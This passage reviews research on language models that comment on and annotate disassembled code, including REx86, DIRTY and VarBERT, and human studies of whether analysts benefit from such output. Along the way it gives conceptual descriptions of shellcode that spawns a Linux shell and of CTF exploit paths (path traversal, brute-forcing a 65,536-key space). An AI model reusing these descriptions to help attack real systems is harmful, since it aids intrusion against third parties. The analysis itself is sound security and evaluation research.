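Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025), in *REx86*, trained small language models to write both kinds of comment on x86 assembly, the language of most laptops, desktops and servers. They wanted a model for analysts who can't send code to an outside company, for instance because they work on a closed network or handle live malware. REx86 runs on one high-end gaming graphics card. Its base model dates from 2024, so its scores don't show what the best current models can do.

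### Restating an instruction and explaining it

Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues (2021), in *Shellcode_IA32*, collected 3,200 pieces of assembly with English descriptions. Most came from shellcode, the short programs that attackers inject into other software. One example starts a command shell on 32-bit Linux. It places the path `/bin//sh` and a list of arguments in memory, then asks Linux to run the file. Three of its instructions show how far a description can be from an explanation:

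| Instruction | Description in the dataset | What the line does for the program |
|---|---|---|
| `push eax`, before the path | Push the contents of `eax` on the stack | Supplies the zero that ends the path |
| `push eax`, after the path | Push the contents of `eax` onto the stack | Supplies the zero that ends the list of arguments |
| `mov al, 11` | Put system call 11 into `al` | Selects `execve`, the Linux call that starts a program |

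The first two instructions are identical but serve different purposes, which a reader can tell only from the surrounding lines. Understanding the third requires knowing how Linux numbers its system calls.

Liguori and colleagues described the instructions so literally because they wanted to train models to write assembly from English, which requires descriptions that specify the instruction. A reverse engineer already has the instruction, so the same text is a trivial comment, like most of DeGPT's comments on stripped code.

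About 16% of the descriptions cover several lines at once. These tend to be more informative but are not always accurate. According to one in the shell example, the code moves `/bin//sh` into the register `ebx`. The code actually puts the address of the path there; the path itself is eight characters long and would not fit in the four-byte register.

### Few commented examples to learn from

Lea and colleagues built a dataset of 5,981 training and test examples for five tasks. Only 193 examples had inline comments and 130 had a header comment, together 5.4% of the total. Almost half of the full dataset consisted of questions and answers that GPT-4o had drawn from x86 manuals and textbooks.

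Another 2,560 training examples were snippets from a public shellcode dataset, each with a description of its intent. The dataset is probably that of Liguori and colleagues, whose training set also had exactly 2,560 examples. If so, REx86 was trained on about thirteen literal descriptions for every program with inline comments.

The commented programs came from Rosetta Code, a collection of solutions to programming exercises; Shell-Storm, an archive of shellcode; and *xorpd solutions*. The last contains one reader's answers to *xchg rax,rax*, a book of 64 assembly riddles printed without explanation. The reader calls the answers "my attempt" and invites corrections, so they are not an official key. Lea and colleagues took roughly 160 samples from *xorpd solutions*, perhaps about half of their commented examples.

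People wrote nearly all of this code by hand, whereas analysts mostly read compiler output. Lea and colleagues found plenty of x86 assembly online but very little commented disassembly, which they list as a limitation. One way to make more training material is the method in *C-ing Clearly*, where a model is given both the assembly and its C source and explains the assembly. That method explains whole functions, so it would have to be adapted to single lines.

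### How REx86 learned

The team trained eight models with between 3 and 34 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama and CodeGemma families. Each example contained an instruction, such as "Write a header comment for this x86 assembly code snippet", the code and the desired answer. For inline comments, the model received a whole program and had to return a list of line numbers with a comment for each. This let it use the rest of the program to explain a line.

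Retraining every weight in such a model takes a lot of memory. Lea and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a matrix of original weights W unchanged and learns a correction from two much smaller matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + (α/r) × AB

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, A has 4,000 rows and r columns, and B has r rows and 4,000 columns. With r = 32, training adjusts 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The setting α controls the strength of the correction AB. The best settings for all eight models were r = 32 and α = 64, which multiply AB by 2.

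The team used 70% of the examples for training, 10% for validation and 20% for the final test. It trained each model for three passes over the training examples. After the second pass, results on the validation examples got worse while results on the training examples kept improving, a sign that the models were starting to memorize. The team therefore kept the version of each model with the best validation results. It chose Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as the most balanced model and named the trained version REx86.

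### Inline comments scored lower than header comments

Lea and colleagues scored each answer by its semantic similarity to the reference text. With A and B standing for the number lists of the two texts, the score is:

cosine similarity = (A · B) ÷ (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A score of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. These were the results on the test examples:

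| Task | Examples in the dataset | REx86 | Best of the eight trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about x86 | 2,877 | 0.612 | 0.612 (REx86) |
| Intent of a snippet | 2,560 | 0.763 | 0.825 (CodeLlama-7B) |
| Filling in missing lines | 221 | 0.532 | 0.540 (CodeLlama-34B) |
| Inline comments | 193 | 0.481 | 0.529 (Qwen2.5-Coder-3B) |
| Header comments | 130 | 0.599 | 0.599 (REx86) |

REx86 was the best of the eight models at header comments but only fifth at inline comments, behind a model less than half its size. Six of them scored lower on inline comments than on headers. The average score was 0.446 for inline comments and 0.493 for headers, a gap of 0.047, compared with 0.118 for REx86.

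REx86 got its highest score on the intent task, which also had the most literal descriptions. This fits Lea and colleagues' explanation that existing models need training because they can describe what an instruction does but not what it is for in the wider program.

The comparison uses only about 39 programs with inline comments and 26 with headers, a fifth of the dataset. The reference comments may also differ in kind. One programmer might note what a register holds, while another explains the next step, so a correct inline comment can easily differ from the reference. The score doesn't distinguish these mismatches from mistakes, and it rewards a trivial comment whenever the reference is also trivial.

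The scores also don't establish that training improved the inline comments. Training raised overall similarity from 0.556 to 0.669, the 20.3% gain reported in the paper's abstract, but Lea and colleagues give the original model's score only for all tasks together. Weighting REx86's five task scores by number of examples reproduces the 0.669. Inline comments make up 3% of that average, so a change of 0.1 in their score would move the total by 0.003.

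The paper's other measure, cross-entropy loss, depends on how much probability the model gives to each word of the reference text. The loss fell by 64.2% for REx86, but a model can lower its loss by learning the format of the answers. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model cut its loss by 65.9% while its similarity score got worse, from 0.565 to 0.470.

### Checking a comment on bit-swapping code

Lea and colleagues print two snippets from the test set, both riddles from *xchg rax,rax*, with comments by REx86 and by the original Qwen model. The comments are headers, but REx86's make specific claims about instructions that a reader can check by hand. *Solutions of xchg rax,rax* (Sanchez, 2016) gives an independent set of answers to the riddles.

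The first snippet repeats one pattern five times on the 32-bit register `eax`. In C notation, the first round looks like this:

```
ecx = (eax & 0xffff0000) >> 16;
eax = (eax & 0x0000ffff) << 16;
eax = eax | ecx;
```

The code swaps the upper and lower 16 bits of the value in `eax`. It shifts the upper half down 16 places into `ecx`, shifts the lower half up 16 places, and joins the two. The other rounds swap smaller groups of bits in the same way.

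The original Qwen model's comment described the snippet as performing "a series of bitwise operations", probably for encryption or data transformation. REx86's comment was much more specific, describing four swaps, of 16, 8, 4 and 2 bits, and giving 1,717,986,919 as the return value for `eax` = 1.

With an input of 1, only the bit at position 0 is set, so following the code means following that one bit:

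| Round | Groups that change places | New position of the bit | `eax` in hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 bits | 16 | `00010000` |
| 2 | 8 bits | 24 | `01000000` |
| 3 | 2 bits | 26 | `04000000` |
| 4 | 4 bits | 30 | `40000000` |
| 5 | 1 bit | 31 | `80000000` |

The result is 2³¹, or 2,147,483,648. REx86's number is wrong and doesn't match its description, since four swaps of 16, 8, 4 and 2 bits would move the bit to position 30 and return 1,073,741,824.

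Counting the 1s in binary is a quicker way to reject the number. The code only moves bits around, so an input with a single 1 must give an output with a single 1, but 1,717,986,919 has seventeen. The number is familiar from machine code, where compilers multiply by it to replace a slow division by 5 or 10, because it equals 2³³ ÷ 5 rounded up. REx86 may have reproduced it from such code in its training data.

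REx86 also left out the fifth round, which swaps single bits, and so missed the purpose of the code. Each of the five rounds flips a different digit of a bit's five-digit binary position, so a bit at position i moves to 31 − i and the snippet reverses the order of all 32 bits. Sanchez identifies it as a bit reversal and calls this the cornerstone of the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into frequencies. Neither model mentioned a reversal. An analyst who knew about it might look for signal processing nearby, but one who relied on the Qwen comment would look for encryption.

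The only mistake Lea and colleagues point out is that REx86 put the 4-bit swap before the 2-bit swap. This mistake is harmless because the rounds change different digits, so their order doesn't affect the result. They present the sample as evidence of greater precision and, more generally, find that REx86 hallucinated less than the original model. The comment is more precise and describes most of the mechanism correctly, but the output it states is a hallucination.

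The listing printed in the paper also has a seven-digit mask in the third round, `0xccccccc`, where Sanchez's version has eight digits. With the shorter mask, the code would lose two of the 32 bits and would no longer be a true reversal. An input of 128, for instance, would return 0. The result for an input of 1 is the same with either mask, so REx86's number is wrong for both versions.

### Checking a comment on register swaps

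The second snippet exchanges the registers `rax` and `rcx` in four different ways. Its third method is the least obvious:

```
add  rax, rcx
sub  rcx, rax
add  rax, rcx
neg  rcx
```

REx86 commented that the first three of these lines are equivalent to `neg rcx` followed by `xchg rax,rcx`. The instruction `neg` changes a number's sign, and `xchg` exchanges two registers. Starting with 5 in `rax` and 3 in `rcx` is enough to test the claim:

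| Actual code | `rax`, `rcx` | REx86's equivalent | `rax`, `rcx` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 3 | Start | 5, 3 |
| `add rax, rcx` | 8, 3 | `neg rcx` | 5, −3 |
| `sub rcx, rax` | 8, −5 | `xchg rax, rcx` | −3, 5 |
| `add rax, rcx` | 3, −5 | | |

The code ends with (3, −5) and REx86's version ends with (−3, 5), so the two aren't equivalent. REx86 named the right instructions in the wrong order, since exchanging first and then negating `rcx` would give (3, −5). It may have copied the instructions from the next two lines of the snippet, where they appear in the order it gave.

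The fourth line, `neg rcx`, turns −5 into 5 and completes the exchange. *Exchanging Registers*, a section of the programming book *Hacker's Delight*, explains why this correction is needed. Swapping with additions and subtractions requires a "reverse subtract", which subtracts in the opposite order to `sub`. x86 has no such instruction for ordinary registers, so the riddle uses the usual subtraction and then changes the sign. A useful inline comment on `neg rcx` would therefore be "corrects the sign and completes the swap" rather than the trivial "negates `rcx`".

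REx86's other claim about the snippet, that three XOR instructions in a row exchange the registers, is right. Lea and colleagues note that it missed the first method, which saves both registers on the stack and loads them back in the opposite order.

The original Qwen model again wrote mostly about "bitwise XOR and arithmetic operations", and its one specific claim, that the snippet leaves a modified value in `rax`, is false. The four exchanges cancel out, so both registers end with their starting values in Sanchez's listing. The listing in the REx86 paper has an extra `xor`, which changes the final value of `rcx` but not of `rax`. REx86 didn't mention the cancellation either.

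An analyst can test a comment in a debugger if it names an input and an output, or two equivalent pieces of code. The comment "a series of bitwise operations" fits the bit reversal, a cipher and thousands of other programs, so no test could refute it. REx86's specific mistakes are therefore better than Qwen's vague comments if someone tests them. An analyst who copies "for `eax` = 1, it returns 1717986919" into a report without running the code is worse off than one who got the vague comment.

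These two examples may also make REx86 look better than it is. Every riddle had both a header and inline comments, so Lea and colleagues could use it once for each task. They don't mention keeping the two versions together in either the training or the test data. If they divided the examples at random, a riddle in the header test had about a 70% chance of appearing in the training data with its inline comments.

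### Students with and without comments

Lea and colleagues also tested whether the comments help people. The participants, undergraduates near the end of a course on reverse engineering malware, had three hours to find out what one program was for.

The team wrote the program for the experiment. Its backstory is that a government has banned all mention of small mammals. The program plants evidence against whoever runs it: it adds squirrel-related addresses to the browser history, saves a manifesto praising squirrels, tries to create an account called "squirrellover" and repeatedly opens a picture of a squirrel. A student solved the task by recognising that the program incriminates its user.

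Each student received the program in a file for IDA Pro. One group's file contained header and inline comments by REx86, another's contained comments by the original Qwen model, and the control group's had no comments. The first two groups could also ask their model questions in a chat window. Assignment was random, and about a quarter of the students were in the control group.

Afterwards, the students with a model rated its help on a five-point scale. The averages suggest that Lea and colleagues coded the answers from −2 to 2, with 0 as neutral:

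| | REx86 | Original Qwen | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| Helped me understand individual lines | 0.50 | −0.39 | not asked |
| Helped me understand the program overall | −0.13 | −0.67 | not asked |
| Chat was helpful | 0.06 | −0.06 | not asked |
| Solved the task | 53% | 31% | 33% |

The models differed most clearly in how much they helped with individual lines, with a one-sided p-value of 0.031. If the two models were equally helpful, a difference this large in REx86's favour would turn up about 3% of the time. But the team asked three such questions, and a usual correction for that would require a p-value below 0.017. Students also rated how helpful the comments felt, and nobody graded the inline comments in the file for accuracy. A student who believed a false comment might well have found it helpful.

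For understanding the program as a whole, both averages were below neutral, though REx86's was only just below.

More students solved the task with REx86, but the groups were small. The reported percentages match 8 of 15 students with REx86, 5 of 16 with Qwen and 3 of 9 with no model. These counts leave out one student from the REx86 group and two from the Qwen group, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the omitted REx86 student failed and both omitted Qwen students succeeded, the rates would be 50% with REx86 and 39% with Qwen.

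The same counts reproduce the paper's p-value of 0.189 for REx86 against Qwen, so the difference could easily be chance. For REx86 against no model, the paper gives 0.916, but that is the p-value for whether REx86 did worse than no model. Lea and colleagues intended to test whether it did better. That test, applied to 8 of 15 and 3 of 9, gives about 0.30, which is stronger evidence for REx86 than the printed value suggests but still far from convincing.

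The exclusions make the result harder to interpret. The team dropped 20 of the 63 students who took part, 3 for empty surveys and 17 for poor work on earlier assignments. The comments can't have affected that earlier work, so it is a better basis for exclusion than results from the experiment itself. But this criterion removed more than a quarter of the usable submissions, and the paper doesn't give the cut-off or the number dropped from each group. The weakest students may benefit most from comments, or be most easily misled by false ones.

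The REx86 and Qwen groups both had a chat window, so they can be compared fairly. But the students with no model had neither comments nor chat, so a difference between them and the other groups can't be credited to the comments alone. The study also can't show whether headers or inline comments had more effect, because the comment groups had both. That would have required one group with only headers and another with only inline comments.

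Understanding each line may also matter less for a task like this one, which asked what a program with just two functions was for. A student could know what every `push` does and still miss the plan to frame the user, which a single good summary might have revealed. Lea and colleagues describe the study as an initial case study with one program and recommend repeating it with professionals and real malware.

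### Line comments in newer experiments

Newer systems also write line comments, but their developers tend to evaluate something other than the comments. For example, *LLMs as Idiomatic Decompilers* (2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter model that translates assembly into Dart, a programming language for apps, and adds detailed comments on the assembly operations. The model scored 71.3 on CodeBLEU, 5.2 points higher than its base model. CodeBLEU compares the recovered code with the original code, so it doesn't measure whether the comments are accurate.

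In Asjad's experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the judge also rated the renamed and commented code 4.89 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 1.46 for Ghidra's raw output. That rating covers all the changes together, and the judge never had to use a comment to answer a question about the code.

The best recent test of comments on single lines used ordinary source code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion, a line that checks whether the function's result is right. Each programmer judged whether ten assertions, some with an explanatory comment, were correct for their functions.

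The study has an exact way to classify comments. The researchers imagine translating the comment into an assertion of its own and comparing when the two would pass or fail:

- An exact comment passes and fails in the same cases as the real assertion.
- An under-specified comment leaves out a condition, so it sometimes passes where the assertion fails.
- An over-specified comment adds a condition, so it sometimes fails where the assertion passes.
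- An incorrect comment does both.

For example, one assertion requires a function's result to be sorted, free of duplicates and made up of elements that two lists share. The under-specified comment leaves out the part about duplicates. A grader could check many comments on assembly the same way, by turning each one into an assertion about registers or memory before and after a line and running the code on many inputs. REx86's claim about `add`, `sub` and `add` would fail on the first pair of numbers above.

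Comments didn't make the programmers' judgements more accurate overall. Even exact comments brought no significant improvement, although people spent about 20 seconds longer on the question than without a comment. Under-specified comments were the most worrying, because people were less accurate with them than with no comment (54.3% against 62.7%) but more confident (4.25 out of 5 against 3.99). That difference in accuracy might be chance, but accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments.

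One explanation is that everything in an under-specified comment is true of the line, and readers don't think to look for what is missing. Readers could make the same mistake with REx86's description of the bit-swapping code, which includes four of the five swaps. A reader who confirms those four may not notice that one is missing.

The programmers also accepted 74% of correct assertions but rejected only 49% of incorrect ones. In a follow-up study, ten people explained their thinking aloud as they answered. For most answers, they started with the English text and then read the code to confirm it. An analyst who reads an inline comment before the instruction beside it may do the same.

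The results may not carry over fully to reverse engineering. The participants could read Python easily and had a description of what each function should do, so comments had little to add. Assembly is much harder to read, so a good comment can help more, but a false one is also harder to catch.

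## Whether machine-generated names and types help readers

A variable name is a very short comment that readers see every time the variable appears. If people tend to read a comment before the code and believe it, they may do the same with a name. In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025) gave 40 people decompiled functions, some with machine-generated names and types and some without, and asked them questions about the code.

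The names and types came from DIRTY, a tool that Chen, Lacomis and colleagues (2021) presented in *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types*. DIRTY is a neural network with 167 million parameters, trained on almost a million functions from GitHub. It takes pseudocode from Hex-Rays and predicts a name and a type for each variable. It can predict only the 48,888 types in its training data, so if a program defines a type that isn't among them, DIRTY substitutes one that is.

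In its developers' tests, DIRTY reproduced 66.4% of the original names and 75.8% of the types exactly. For functions that were not in the training data, the figures were 36.9% and 56.4%. The study can help show how readers react to a bad name, but not how often a current model produces one, because DIRTY is much older and smaller than today's language models.

### Four functions and eight questions

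Yang and colleagues took four functions of at most 50 lines from Coreutils, OpenSSL and the web server lighttpd. Each function made sense on its own, had nested branches or loops, and contained at least three variables that DIRTY had renamed or retyped. A professional reverse engineer helped the team write two questions per function, such as what value a variable would hold at a certain line or what the function could return. These questions test understanding better than those in the DeGPT study, which asked only for a snippet's purpose.

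The participants were 30 students, nine professionals and one unemployed person, all with some reverse-engineering experience. Each participant saw all four functions, and the team randomly assigned each function to appear as either plain Hex-Rays output or the same output with DIRTY's names and types. The team had already excluded two other people who answered faster than one of the researchers could read the question.

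The printed versions of the code keep the functions' original names in both conditions. If participants saw the same text, they knew from the start that `postorder` walks through a tree. Variable names might matter more in stripped code, which lacks the original function names.

### Correctness and time

Some people are better at these questions than others, and some questions are harder. To allow for this, the team fitted a model in which p is the probability of a correct answer and DIRTY is 1 for readers who had its annotations and 0 for the rest:

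log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = constant + b × DIRTY + experience + reader + question

The estimate of b was −0.074, with a standard error of 0.227. If 70% of readers would answer a question correctly without DIRTY, this estimate implies that about 68% would with it. But the usual 95% range for b runs from about −0.52 to 0.37, or from 58% to 77% of readers answering correctly. The experiment found no effect on correctness, but it was too small to rule out a useful benefit or a fairly serious harm.

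Readers with DIRTY took 26 seconds longer per question on average, with an uncertainty range from about 7 seconds faster to 59 seconds slower. The difference could be chance, but a large time saving looks unlikely. Four of the researchers had helped develop DIRTY, so they had little reason to want this result.

The averages conceal large differences between functions. The paper shows the share of correct answers in a chart without printing percentages, so this table gives only the direction where the text states it:

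| Function | What it does | Correct answers with DIRTY | Time with DIRTY |
|---|---|---|---|
| `buffer_append_path_len` | Joins two file paths with a single separator | More | About the same (242 seconds against 256) |
| `twos_complement` | Copies a number, changing its sign if asked to | More | Less |
| `postorder` | Visits every node of a tree, children before parents | Fewer on one question | Not stated |
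| `array_extract_element_klen` | Finds an element of an array by its key | Not stated | Over 3.5 minutes more for correct answers to one question |

In the path function, DIRTY wrongly gave the first argument, a text buffer, the type `SSL`, which OpenSSL uses for encrypted connections. But it correctly labelled the second argument as a string, `str`, and both questions dealt with variables related to that argument. The harm from a bad annotation depends partly on whether the reader's task involves that part of the code.

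### What readers preferred

Participants also rated how each argument's name and type affected their understanding, on a five-point scale from "prevented" to "provided immediate". They clearly preferred DIRTY's names to Hex-Rays's, by about one point, but showed no clear preference between the two tools' types.

These ratings were a poor guide to performance. Readers of `twos_complement` did better with DIRTY, yet many of them said its types had hindered them, while nobody who saw the plain version complained about the types. Across all functions, readers with DIRTY who answered incorrectly tended to rate its types as more helpful than readers who answered correctly did (p = 0.025).

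This doesn't prove that trust caused the mistakes. Participants gave the ratings after answering, and a person who has misunderstood a function has no reason to find its labels confusing. Type ratings were also only very weakly correlated with correctness (0.10). The best evidence that misplaced trust can cause errors comes from `postorder`.

### Two labels on the wrong arguments

The function `postorder` takes a tree, a function to call on each node, and some extra information to pass along. One question listed these three roles and asked readers to match them to the arguments. These are the relevant lines, slightly shortened:

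```
Hex-Rays:
postorder(_QWORD *a1, __int64 (*a2)(__int64, _QWORD *), __int64 a3)
v5 = a2(a3, a1);

DIRTY:
postorder(tree234 *t, void *e, cmpfn234 cmp)
ret = (e)(cmp, t);
```

Hex-Rays had already given `a2` a function type, though in ugly notation. DIRTY replaced that type with `void *`, which can point to anything, and gave the third argument a type and name that suggest a comparison function. Its labels correctly indicate that the code involves a tree and a function, but the function label is on the wrong argument.

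Almost everyone with the plain version answered correctly, while nearly half of those with DIRTY's version got it wrong (p = 0.011). The team had expected this confusion and asked readers to explain their answers, and the explanations were consistent with it. This makes the p-value stronger evidence than it would be if the team had picked the most striking of eight questions after seeing the results.

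The readers who answered correctly looked at how the code used the arguments. One pointed out that the call on line 6 requires `e` to be the function, "at odds with the type information in the arguments". Another wrote, "I ignored the types and looked at the use". Those who answered incorrectly relied on the labels. One said "The main giveaway is the naming", and another called the names "very intuitive".

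The paper lists 12 participants in the first group and eight in the second, with one person in both, so the exact split is unclear. More than half the readers noticed the conflict or at least avoided the mistake. The others missed the conflict even though the proof was in a single line of code on the same screen.

### A type with the right name and the wrong layout

In the array function, the bad annotations seem to have cost readers time. Without its type conversions, the plain version of one line fetches the value at this address:

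`8 * index + *(a1 + 8)`

An experienced reader recognises that the code is looking up an element of an array, because it loads a pointer stored 8 bytes into a record and then moves forward 8 bytes for each element. DIRTY gave the record the type `array_t_0`, which is very close in name to the original type, `array`, but has a different layout. In `array_t_0`, the field 8 bytes in is called `size`, so the annotated line appears to add an index to a size and use the sum as an address.

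DIRTY also gave the name `ret` to a variable that the function never returns, and called the length of the key `index`. Yang and colleagues suspect that `ret` and `size` account for much of the delay, because readers had to check every return statement and puzzle over the strange address. Their interpretation is plausible, but the paper doesn't report a significance test for the three-and-a-half-minute gap, and the delay applies only to people who eventually answered correctly.

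### Similarity to the original and benefit to the reader

Researchers usually evaluate naming tools with intrinsic measures, which score the output itself, most often by its similarity to the developer's names. Experts' ratings of the output are also intrinsic. Extrinsic measures test what people can do with the output, such as how many questions they answer correctly. The simplest intrinsic measure, exact match, can be unreasonably strict. In their paper on the naming tool VarBERT, *Len or index or count, anything but v1*, Pal, Bajaj and colleagues (2024) had to count `enable` as a failure because the developer had written `enabled`.

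Yang and colleagues checked whether more forgiving measures predicted their readers' performance. Jaccard similarity divides the number of text fragments that two sets of names share by the number that occur in either. BERTScore and VarCLR compare meanings, and 12 programmers also rated the similarity by hand. The correlations below run from −1 to 1:

| Measure of similarity | Correlation with time taken | Correlation with correct answers |
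|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.52 | −0.22 |
| BLEU | 0.26 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| VarCLR | 0.26 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| BERTScore | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.23 |
| Programmers' ratings of names | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Programmers' ratings of types | 0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |

There were only four functions, so these correlations depend on how each measure ranks four items, and two unrelated rankings of four items agree completely one time in 24. Taken literally, several rows mean that readers were slower and less accurate when the names were closer to the originals, but four functions are weak evidence for that. BLEU and VarCLR probably have identical results because they put the functions in the same order.

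The correlations also include only readers who had DIRTY's version. If DIRTY happened to do best on a hard function, good names would seem to slow people down. The experiment therefore can't show that accurate names do harm, but it also doesn't support the common assumption that more accurate names improve understanding.

The `postorder` example shows more clearly why an intrinsic measure can fail. The team joined all the names and types from a function into one text before calculating Jaccard similarity, which ignores order. Putting DIRTY's two labels on the right arguments would hardly have changed the score but would probably have prevented most of the wrong answers.

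*A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization* (Stapleton, Gambhir and colleagues, 2020) made the same comparison for comments, with more pieces of code. In the experiment, 45 students and professional developers read Java methods drawn from a set of 50. Each method came with a summary written by either a programmer or a neural network that is now long out of date. Answers averaged 3.52 out of 5 with the programmers' summaries and 3.40 with the machine's, a small but significant difference. The experiment had no group without summaries, so it can't show whether either kind helped.

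The quality of the answers correlated only weakly with the summaries' BLEU (0.14) and ROUGE (0.15) scores, and even less with readers' own ratings of the summaries (−0.02). Readers could not tell which comments were helping them, much like those who disliked DIRTY's types for `twos_complement`.

### When names help and when they mislead

Pal and colleagues got a better result for machine-generated names. In their study, 27 students who had taken reverse-engineering training each saw 13 decompiled functions, some with VarBERT's variable names and some without, and chose the right description of each function from four options:

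| Participants | Correct without names | Correct with names | Time without names | Time with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 55% | 67% | 124 seconds | 110 seconds |
| 4 experts | 84% | 100% | 94 seconds | 96 seconds |
| 4 intermediates | 65% | 76% | 141 seconds | 98 seconds |
| 19 novices | 47% | 60% | 127 seconds | 115 seconds |

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Pal and colleagues used only functions for which VarBERT had predicted at least 75% of the names correctly, so they measured the value of mostly correct names. An analyst, who doesn't have the original names, can't filter functions this way. Names are also well suited to the task of choosing a description, because a few good ones can reveal a function's general purpose, but they may not help a reader work out a particular value.

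Even names written by people can mislead. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain six Java methods from widely used libraries, with the method names hidden. For each method, some developers saw the original variable names from the start, while others began with single letters and received the original names in two later steps. Developers were significantly faster with the original names on three methods. On two others, however, the only developers who gave wrong answers or gave up were those who had seen the original names from the start.

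One of the two was `replaceChars`, which replaces individual characters. Given "hello", the search characters "el" and the replacements "ip", it changes every e to i and every l to p, and returns "hippo". Two of the four developers who started with the real names thought it replaced one whole string with another, which would give "hiplo". They got this idea from the parameter names and never corrected it. Everyone who started with single letters understood the function correctly, although they later saw the same names. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that a misleading name misleads readers less if they have already studied the code.

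### From names to comments

The same habit could make comments misleading. A reader who accepts `cmp` as the function in `postorder` would probably also accept the comment "calls the third argument on each node". In both cases, the reader could find the error by checking one line of code. Analysts could reduce the risk by reading a short function before its comment, though a good comment would then save them less time.

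A false comment has an advantage over a false name because it leaves the code unchanged. If DIRTY's mistake had been in a comment, the first line of the function would still have contained the correct type from Hex-Rays. Readers can also skip or hide a comment, but a false name appears wherever the program uses the variable, so they have to keep translating it in their heads.

But this repetition can also expose the error. Some readers noticed the wrong names in `postorder` because they appeared in the call that contradicted them. A header comment, by contrast, may be a hundred lines from the evidence against it.

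Comments also have more room than names to express doubt. A model can write "probably a callback", but a name like `cmp` looks equally certain whether or not it is a guess. *REFORGE* (2026), a benchmark of how well current models recover function names, also examines how much a short list of candidates improves on a single prediction. A list is more likely to include the right name, and it would also remind the analyst that the model is guessing.

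## Forty-eight reverse engineers working with and without a model

The people who answered questions about `postorder` saw one function at a time, with DIRTY's labels already in place. An analyst with a whole program has to choose which functions to open, when to ask a model about them and whether to believe the answer. Basque and colleagues recorded 48 people doing this for a total of 109 hours. Their work is the fullest study so far of whether a model speeds up reverse engineers or misleads them, and it received a Distinguished Paper Award at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

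The participants worked in 2024 and 2025 with models such as GPT-4o, so the results don't show how much a current model would help. When Doria and colleagues tested newer models on the same two programs without human help, three did about as well as the best participants at understanding the programs.

### What practitioners use models for

Before the experiment, the team surveyed 153 practitioners online. Students were the largest group, at 43.1%, and 41.2% of all respondents had more than three years of experience in reverse engineering. They reported using models for these jobs:

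| Job | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Summarising a function | 63.7% |
| Recognising a well-known function or algorithm | 28.8% |
| Renaming variables | 28.1% |
| Renaming functions | 23.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 17.1% |
| Explaining a library function | 2.1% |

Most respondents (67.8%) called models occasionally beneficial, while 25.2% called them highly advantageous and 7.0% unhelpful. (A table in the paper's appendix has slightly different shares of 68.0%, 23.5% and 8.5%.) Respondents liked models for explaining known algorithms and making code more readable. They complained about wrong answers that wasted their time, and about generic or superficial explanations, which sound much like the trivial comments that Hu and colleagues counted.

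The survey can't show how many reverse engineers use models, because the team recruited mostly through personal and professional contacts and looked for people who had already tried a model on this kind of work.

### Two programs, one with a model

The 48 participants came from the survey. Half called themselves experts and averaged six years of experience, while the other half called themselves novices and averaged two. The team excluded three other participants because one submitted an empty explanation, one submitted an irrelevant explanation and one ran the program.

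Each participant worked on both programs in random order and had a model for only one of them, which the team also chose at random. A difference between sessions with and without a model is therefore good evidence of the model's effect.

Participants worked in IDA Pro through a web browser. In the session with a model, they could right-click a function and ask for any of the six jobs in the survey, or type a question into a chat box. They could choose Gemini Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three OpenAI models, with GPT-4o as the default. The built-in requests sent the model the pseudocode of a single function, so, as in DeGPT, the model usually didn't receive the code that called the function. Participants had no debugger and couldn't run the programs.

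Each program was a stripped binary with 26 functions, compiled from a little over 400 lines of source code. As in a capture-the-flag hacking contest, each one protected a secret text called the flag. Participants had to explain in writing how an attacker could read the flag, but they didn't have to obtain it.

The first program, RPC, is a server that carries out commands sent over a network. It encodes messages in Base64, which represents data as letters and digits, compresses them with run-length encoding and encrypts them. Only the administrator may load the flag, so an attacker has to find the administrator's user name in the code and notice that the key protecting the password is guessable because it comes from a random-number generator seeded with the current time. After logging in, the attacker sends a specific sequence of commands to load and return the flag.

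The second program, Secrets, stores encrypted files for several users. It derives a key from each user's password and saves a hash of the key, a short number calculated from it, in a file called `.shadow`. The program doesn't stop users from reading files outside their own folder, so the command `show ../admin/.shadow` reveals the administrator's hash, which is called a path traversal attack. The key depends on only two bytes, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible keys. An attacker can hash every possible key, find the one that matches and decrypt the flag.

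### How the team scored understanding

Every explanation could earn up to eight points:

| Points for | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Naming known algorithms | Base64, run-length encoding, TEA (3 points) | AES, DJB2 (2 points) |
| Describing the program | The data is encrypted or hashed; the number of the command that reads the flag (2 points) | It manages files; it can encrypt them; it keeps a hash in `.shadow` (3 points) |
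| Finding the weaknesses | The administrator's name and password; the generator that starts from the time (2 points) | The weak key; the path traversal (2 points) |
| A fully correct solution | 1 point | 1 point |

TEA, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm, is a simple cipher, and DJB2 is a hash function. Two researchers scored the 96 explanations separately, and their scores matched on 82. The paper doesn't mention hiding from the scorers which participants had used a model.

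The main measure combines the score with speed:

understanding rate = understanding score ÷ minutes spent

This is a better test than the one in the DeGPT task study, which asked only for the purpose of short snippets, but it still favours the model somewhat. On RPC, a participant could earn four points by naming three algorithms and mentioning encryption, and a model can supply all four facts from summaries of single functions. The average novice scored 3.79 on RPC, so a participant who copied those facts into an explanation would have beaten that average without knowing how to reach the flag.

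Stopping early can also raise a person's rate. Three points in 20 minutes is 0.15 points per minute, while a perfect score in 80 minutes is 0.10.

### Novices gained, and experts mostly didn't

These are the main comparisons between sessions with and without a model. The paper uses the word "artifacts" for annotations, which here include names, types and comments:

| Measure | Without a model | With a model | Test |
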